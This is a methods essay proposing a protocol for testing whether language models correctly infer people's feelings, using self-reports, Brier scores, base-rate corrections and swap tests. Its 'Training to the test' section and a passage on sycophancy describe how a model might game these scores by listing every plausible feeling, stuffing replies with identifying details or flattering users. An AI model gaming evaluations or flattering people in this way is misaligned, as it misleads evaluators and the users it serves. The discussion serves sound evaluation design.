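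For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected records like this from 1,000 people. Each person described a recent emotional event and explained, among other things, why it mattered, who was responsible and how much control they had. They then chose all the emotions that applied. Those who chose any positive emotions chose about four on average, and those who chose any negative ones chose between three and four. *Reconceptualizing Emotion Recognition Ability* criticises tests that assume one correct emotion. A form that allowed only one would have made the laid-off user choose between relief and shame.

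In Sun and colleagues' study, a chatbot asked participants questions and assembled their answers into a story, which they could correct. This method produces fuller accounts, but it may add details or remove hints, so targets in this test should write their own messages.

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 19 adults who used a support chatbot in daily life, completing 1,093 sessions over two weeks. At the start of each session, they rated how good or bad they felt, how agitated they were and how much in control they felt. The system made its own estimates at the same time but never showed them, so they couldn't influence the ratings.

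Neither team had people record beforehand what they wanted from a reply. Zhu and colleagues did ask people about their goals and needs, but only in relation to products. Asking people what they want from a reply seems worthwhile, since participants in the study by Quan and colleagues wanted different things at different times, including reassurance, motivation and somebody to listen.

### Step 2: Get a reply and a guess in separate runs

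The model writes a reply to the message. In a new session, without access to that reply, it reads the same message and estimates how likely the target is to have felt each emotion on a list. Separate sessions are necessary because a model that has just listed someone's feelings might mention them in a reply when it otherwise wouldn't have. A model that has just written "you must be grieving" might also give grief a higher probability. Before seeing the list, the model should answer an open question about what the target felt, because seeing "relief" on a list could prompt a guess that the message alone would not.

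*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure. Eleven people had 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged changes in their own emotions. The researchers then had 11 models go through each conversation, draft a reply at every turn and predict the person's tags. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had also collected both replies and emotion estimates from Bing Chat. The procedure described here adds probabilities, which are standard in forecasting and let a model get credit for being unsure.

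### Step 3: Score both against the record

For the guesses, count each feeling as 1 if the target recorded it and 0 if not. Then:

error = average of (stated probability − 1 or 0)²

This is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to check rain forecasts. A perfect guess has an error of 0, and a model that always outputs 50% has an error of 0.25.

| Feeling | In the user's record | Model's estimate | Guess from the situation alone |
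|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| Shame | Yes | 40% | 30% |
| Worry about money | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Grief | No | 50% | 70% |
| Anger | No | 20% | 50% |

The model's error is 0.156. Suppose it still writes the warm reply, whose F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is only 0.4. The model estimated that relief was likely but left it out of the reply. If we tested only the reply, the model would seem to have missed her relief, and if we tested only the estimates, nothing would seem wrong.

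To score the replies, one group of coders, who haven't seen the record, lists the feelings that each reply attributes to the target. Another group compares each list with the record, using the 0-to-2 scale from *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*. This avoids asking whether a reply "communicates an understanding", a question on which even experts agreed poorly. Coders also mark expressed sympathy, and targets rate how warm the reply seems and how well they were understood.

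A long questionnaire wouldn't necessarily separate these impressions. One set that Kumar and colleagues tested has nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of the nine, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation. Two or three clearly different questions would provide almost as much information.

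*AttuneBench* provides some evidence that these scores can diverge. The quality of a model's draft replies correlated at most 0.25 with any other measure, including how well the model predicted emotions. However, a model judge scored the drafts, and the people in the conversations never saw them.

Quan and colleagues did ask the targets to rate, after each session, how well the chatbot had understood them. The ratings showed little relation to the error in the chatbot's hidden estimates. For estimates of how good or bad people felt, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.17 to 0.15, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. This is much better evidence than the ten printed cases from the Yin study, but it could mean either that accuracy matters little to how understood people feel or that the chatbot didn't convey what it had correctly estimated. Scoring the replies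 as well as the estimates would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Step 4: Subtract what the situation gives away

A model can earn a good score by knowing how most people feel after losing a job. To remove this advantage, researchers calculate what a guess based only on the situation would have scored:

corrected score = (model's score − baseline score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline score)

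A corrected score of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, 1 means it was perfect, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline. In the table above, the last column shows the share of other people in the same situation who reported each feeling. Using those shares to guess the laid-off user's feelings gives a baseline error of 0.382. The model's error is 0.156 and a perfect error is 0, so the model's corrected score is (0.156 − 0.382) ÷ (0 − 0.382), or 0.59.

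The same formula works for replies. A reply based on the situation alone would mention the two most common feelings, worry and grief, and get an F1 score of 0.4. The warm reply also scores 0.4, so its corrected score is 0. The plain reply scores 0.8, which becomes (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.67.

In a real evaluation, researchers should average the scores and baselines over all targets before dividing. If a target's feelings are entirely typical, the baseline error may be close to zero, and dividing by it would make a trivial difference look large.

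Evaluators also have to decide how similar a situation must be to count in the baseline. If the baseline includes anything bad that happened at work, a model gets credit just for knowing that a layoff is worse than a dull meeting. But matching the target on too many details, such as the weekday she was laid off and her exact years of service, will leave nobody to compare her with. The baseline should also leave out the target's own answers.

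Personality researchers already make this kind of correction by subtracting the sample's average answer on each item from each person's answer, as *Who Did I Swipe On?* describes.

Researchers have also applied it to language models, though not to supportive replies. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models predicted individuals' answers to survey questions from descriptions of those individuals. Their predictions followed the average answers closely, with a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions. But a baseline that ignored the descriptions and predicted the average of other people's answers for everybody scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Without the baseline, the 0.77 correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models understood individuals.

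Uncorrected scores may give models an especially large advantage. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predicted social norms better than nearly every individual person. If models are also better at predicting how people typically feel, an uncorrected comparison between a model and a doctor would partly measure how well each predicts the average patient's feelings.

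The correction helps little if everyone in the sample feels what one would expect. In *Reading Between the Minds*, the study of new mothers, stereotypes improved accuracy most when the mother's own thoughts were typical. Researchers should therefore collect many records, then select a larger share of people with unusual or concealed feelings for the remaining steps. Coders can find concealed feelings by comparing each record with the message, much as Hodges and Kezer's coders compared private thoughts with spoken words.

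This creates three groups that need separate results. Someone who writes "I'm so relieved" after a layoff is unusual but easy to understand. The laid-off user only hints at her relief, so she is a better test of inference. If a third person's message shows no trace of relief, the best a model can do is say it doesn't know or ask a question.

Oversampling people with unusual feelings also changes the average error. Suppose they are 20% of the people in the situation but half of the sample. If the model's error is 0.10 for people with typical feelings and 0.25 for those with unusual ones, the unweighted average is 0.175. Weighted to match the actual population, the average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.13. The baseline's error needs to be weighted the same way.

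### Step 5: Ask targets to find their own reply

In a swap test, a target sees the reply written for them among replies written for other people in the same situation, and tries to pick their own. Suppose the laid-off user is in a group with three others who lost long-held jobs: one is grieving, one is furious and one is mainly afraid of losing the house. The model replies to each of them, and all four people see all four replies in random order. With k replies to choose from:

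swap score = (share of correct picks − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

The score is 0 for guessing and 1 if everyone finds their own reply. If 110 of 200 people (55%) in such groups choose correctly, the swap score is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.49.

A model that sent everyone the same warm reply would score 0, however much people liked it. A model also couldn't raise its score by writing one especially kind reply. If all four people picked that reply, exactly one would be right, which is no better than guessing.

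The swap test is useful because models' replies tend to follow a template, as Gueorguieva and colleagues found. *HEART* also found that models relied on a narrow set of strategies, mainly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. Their messages sounded consistently warm but often lacked deeper personalisation. The swap test measures whether the remaining differences between replies matter to the people who receive them.

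The main risk is that people will recognise their reply by a detail rather than by an accurate inference. The laid-off user could find hers by looking for "eleven years". *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) notes a similar problem with personalised AI: an answer that begins "as a marketing expert" may otherwise be generic. Editors should remove names, dates and other facts that identify a message.

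As a check, onlookers can then read a target's message, but not the private record, and try to pick the reply written for it. If targets are right 55% of the time and onlookers 45%, the gap suggests that the replies fit the targets in ways the onlookers couldn't see. If onlookers do as well as targets, the replies may only reflect what is obvious from the messages.

No published study appears to have used a swap test on supportive replies, but studies have used similar methods in other settings. The study of creative work gave some participants an AI with another person's profile, chosen at random. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), people tried to pick a real person's answers from imitations by language models. Five strangers chose some of the imitations more often than the real answers, but seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. The groups were tiny, but the result supports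 asking someone who knows the person, and the target has the best access to their own feelings.

A cheaper alternative is to ask onlookers which reply uses the details of the conversation more specifically. *EmoStance* (2026) did this, and separately asked which reply better matched the person's emotional state. The question about specificity can identify generic replies, but a specific reply can still be wrong.

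### Step 6: Vary warmth and accuracy independently

The remaining step measures how much warmth and accuracy each contribute to a rating. Researchers write four replies to each target, using the private record to make the content correct or incorrect. For the laid-off user, the replies could be these, each 27 words long:

| | Correct content | Incorrect content |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry this week has been so hard. It sounds like you're relieved to be out, and ashamed of feeling relieved. Please be gentle with yourself." | "I'm so sorry this week has been so hard. It sounds like you're grieving for the job, and angry at losing it. Please be gentle with yourself." |
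| Plain | "You lost your job on Thursday after eleven years. It sounds like you're relieved to be out, and ashamed of feeling relieved. You also mentioned your husband." | "You lost your job on Thursday after eleven years. It sounds like you're grieving for the job, and angry at losing it. You also mentioned your husband." |

The incorrect feelings should be ones that somebody else had in the same situation. Absurd ones would be too easy to spot, and the test would exaggerate how much accuracy matters. The plain replies need neutral sentences to match the others in length, though even a bare restatement of facts may come across as attentive.

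Each target rates one randomly chosen reply, and onlookers who have read only the message rate the replies too. The averages over many targets, on a scale from 1 to 7, might be:

| | Warm, correct | Warm, incorrect | Plain, correct | Plain, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Onlookers | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The effect of warmth is the average gap between warm and plain replies with the same content. The effect of accuracy is the average gap between correct and incorrect replies with the same style:

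warmth effect for targets = [(5.8 − 4.9) + (4.6 − 3.3)] ÷ 2 = 1.1

accuracy effect for targets = [(5.8 − 4.6) + (4.9 − 3.3)] ÷ 2 = 1.4

For onlookers, the same calculations give 1.5 points for warmth and 0 for accuracy. With results like these, onlookers' ratings would measure only warmth, while targets' ratings would reflect both warmth and accuracy. Accuracy also matters less to these targets when the reply is warm (1.2 points) than when it is plain (1.6), as we would expect if kindness makes people more forgiving of a misreading.

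The closest published experiment, *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010), surveyed 133 people using videos in which a robot's response to a good or bad situation was accurate, neutral or inaccurate. People trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the person's feelings. In bad situations, though, they rated its empathic abilities higher when it responded as if the situation were good. The experiment varied accuracy but not warmth, and a cheerful response may have seemed warmer. These results are also a reason to ask about trust as well as empathy, since an inaccurate response can lower trust but raise empathy ratings.

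Ibrahim and colleagues varied warmth by having a model rewrite replies in a warmer or colder style without changing the facts. Varying warmth and accuracy independently in replies to people who have written about real troubles is a new combination. Researchers would knowingly be sending some of these people inaccurate replies, so they should exclude anyone in crisis and explain the experiment afterwards.

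The design also needs a large sample. Researchers would need about 350 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting a warmth or accuracy effect of 0.3 standard deviations. They would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting that the effect of accuracy is 0.3 standard deviations smaller in warm replies than in other replies.

### Conversations of several turns

Models rarely ask questions in studies of single replies, and the steps so far would give them no credit for doing so. In a conversation, researchers can measure what a question achieves by having the model estimate the target's feelings again after the answer:

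value of a question = error before the answer − error after the answer

Suppose the model asks the laid-off user, "What was it like to wake up on Friday after sleeping through?" She says it was lovely and then she felt awful about it. If the model's error falls from 0.156 to 0.036, the question's value is the reduction, 0.12. Almost any answer provides some information, so this reduction should be compared with the one from a stock question such as "How are you feeling?"

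Sun and colleagues' results suggest that people's answers would help. When models were given people's own explanations of why an event had affected them, they became more accurate about how those people had judged it, but did not consistently get better at choosing the right emotions. Most models became less accurate when they used explanations they had generated themselves. As in Eyal, Steffel and Epley's experiments with people, being told someone's perspective seems to work better than imagining it.

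Fourteen of the 19 participants in Quan and colleagues' study valued clarification and follow-up questions, but one said the questions weren't on the right track. A model that asks five questions before saying anything useful may understand people accurately and still exhaust them, so evaluators should also report how many questions the model asked and ask targets whether the questions were welcome.

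The Brier score already rewards stated uncertainty, so evaluators don't need to add a bonus for it. Of the ten people who sent identical messages, seven were relieved. A model that gives each person a 100% chance of relief has an average squared error of 0.30. A model that says 50% has an error of 0.25, and one that says 70% has an error of 0.21, the lowest possible without further information. Coders can score written replies the same way by translating phrases such as "you may be relieved" into rough probabilities.

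*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) proposes that a system that draws conclusions about young people's mental health from their conversations should distinguish what it observed from what it inferred, state the limits of its inferences, and defer to the young person about how they experienced an event.

Deferring also means accepting correction. If the laid-off user writes, "No, I'm not grieving," the model should stop treating them as grieving, both in its next reply and several turns or days later. Quan and colleagues' system saved recent corrections in its memory, but nine participants said their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. Six said the chatbot had incorporated their feedback. Evaluators should therefore check again after a delay whether the model still follows a correction.

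A model's assessment of how a conversation went can't replace the target's. In Quan and colleagues' study, participants were more agitated after their conversations than the system estimated, by an average of 1.1 points on a nine-point scale. An evaluation that relied on the system's estimates would have exaggerated how much the system calmed people.

A model should accept what users say about their feelings without agreeing with everything else they say. Targets' ratings are unlikely to reveal sycophantic agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts identified replies that endorsed a user's judgement, and a majority of ordinary raters recognised only 60% of them. Telling models to act like a friend or a therapist changed how often they endorsed such judgements, but the replies' ratings for helpfulness and desirability stayed broadly similar. A separate score for sycophancy, such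 as the one in *FIGS*, should accompany targets' ratings.

### Cost, privacy and culture

Asking targets can be inexpensive. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each first-person record and £1.68 for each onlooker's, so five onlookers per story cost £8.40, twice as much as asking the target. The whole collection cost about £9,000. Quan and colleagues paid participants up to $80 for two weeks, or about $1.40 per session. Conversations take more work if people have to comment on every turn, and Lubrano and colleagues found that their participants often preferred shorter conversations.

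A pilot study for *EMPA* (2026) used a cheaper substitute. Annotators studied a card describing a person's concerns and state of mind, then took that person's perspective and scored each reply separately for how well it picked up unspoken intent and how emotionally attuned it was. This helps in early development, but it tests whether a reply suits the card, and the card's writer may have given the character the feelings anyone would expect.

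The best test cases are often the most private ones. People write about shame, illness and marriages, and their messages contain information about others who never agreed to take part. Quan and colleagues decided not to release their conversations and diaries. Lubrano and colleagues published theirs after obtaining consent and removing identifying details, which lets other teams check the results. As a compromise, an independent organisation could keep the records and run models on them, but it would need to make sure the companies supplying the models didn't retain the messages.

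Because self-reports can be unreliable, some targets should complete the record again the next day without seeing their earlier answers. If the two records agree only moderately, nobody should expect a model to match either closely.

The baseline should come from people in the target's own society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average error in estimating social norms ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies, even after the researchers removed each society's general tendency to give higher or lower ratings. A baseline written by a model would therefore be more accurate for some societies than for others. Human data are also limited to the people sampled. Everyone in *CAREBench* was an English speaker from the US or UK, so its records can't show how people in Japan, for example, usually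 feel after a layoff.

### Training to the test

Developers can train a model to raise almost any score, and some already train on empathy scores. *PERM* (2026) built a reward from them and asked users which of two responses did more to understand and look after a person's feelings. Because that question combines understanding and care, a single answer can't show whether the model became more accurate or only more caring. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) used a model judge to score replies from the perspective of a described user, including whether they would make that user want to share more. A model trained on such scores could learn to say what the judge predicts people want to hear.

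A model could exploit each part of the protocol in a different way. If trained for recall, it could list every plausible feeling, which is why precision matters. If trained on the swap test, it could fill its replies with identifying details, and if trained on targets' ratings, it could flatter the targets. Exploiting every part at once would be harder, especially if evaluators recruit new targets each time, because a model can't memorise private records that haven't been written yet. Lubrano and colleagues ask developers not to train on their published conversations but acknowledge that they can't enforce this.

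### What to report

Combining the results into a single score would lose most of the benefit of testing separately. In *AttuneBench*, the overall scores of the 11 models ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of several replies a person would prefer, but the worst at judging from that person's perspective what a reply did and should have done. A developer choosing a model needs to know both results.

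A report should therefore state:

- *The criterion:* who supplied it, what they recorded, and whether they did so before or after seeing a reply.
- *Accuracy:* separate scores for the model's estimates and its replies, with and without the base-rate correction, and how the researchers defined the situation.
- *Difficult cases:* results for people with typical, unusual and concealed feelings, and the weights used to combine them.
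- *Warmth:* expressed sympathy in the text and perceived warmth, with targets' and onlookers' ratings kept apart.
- *The swap test:* the number of replies to choose from, what the editors removed, and how well onlookers did.
- *The human comparison:* who the people were, how long they had, what they knew about the target and how much they wrote.
- *The model:* its version and instructions, whether it could ask questions, and whether it might have trained on the test data.
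- *The sample:* the number of people as well as conversations, since the 1,093 sessions in *PAIR* came from only 19 people.
- *Differences between groups:* in *AttuneBench*, models' scores for tracking emotions averaged 0.31 for people without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for people with one. Only 11 people took part, but people with a diagnosis may be among those who most need a chatbot to understand them.
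- *The claim:* a headline that names the measure, such as "strangers rated its replies as warmer" or "it identified unusual feelings more often than nurses did", instead of "it has more empathy".
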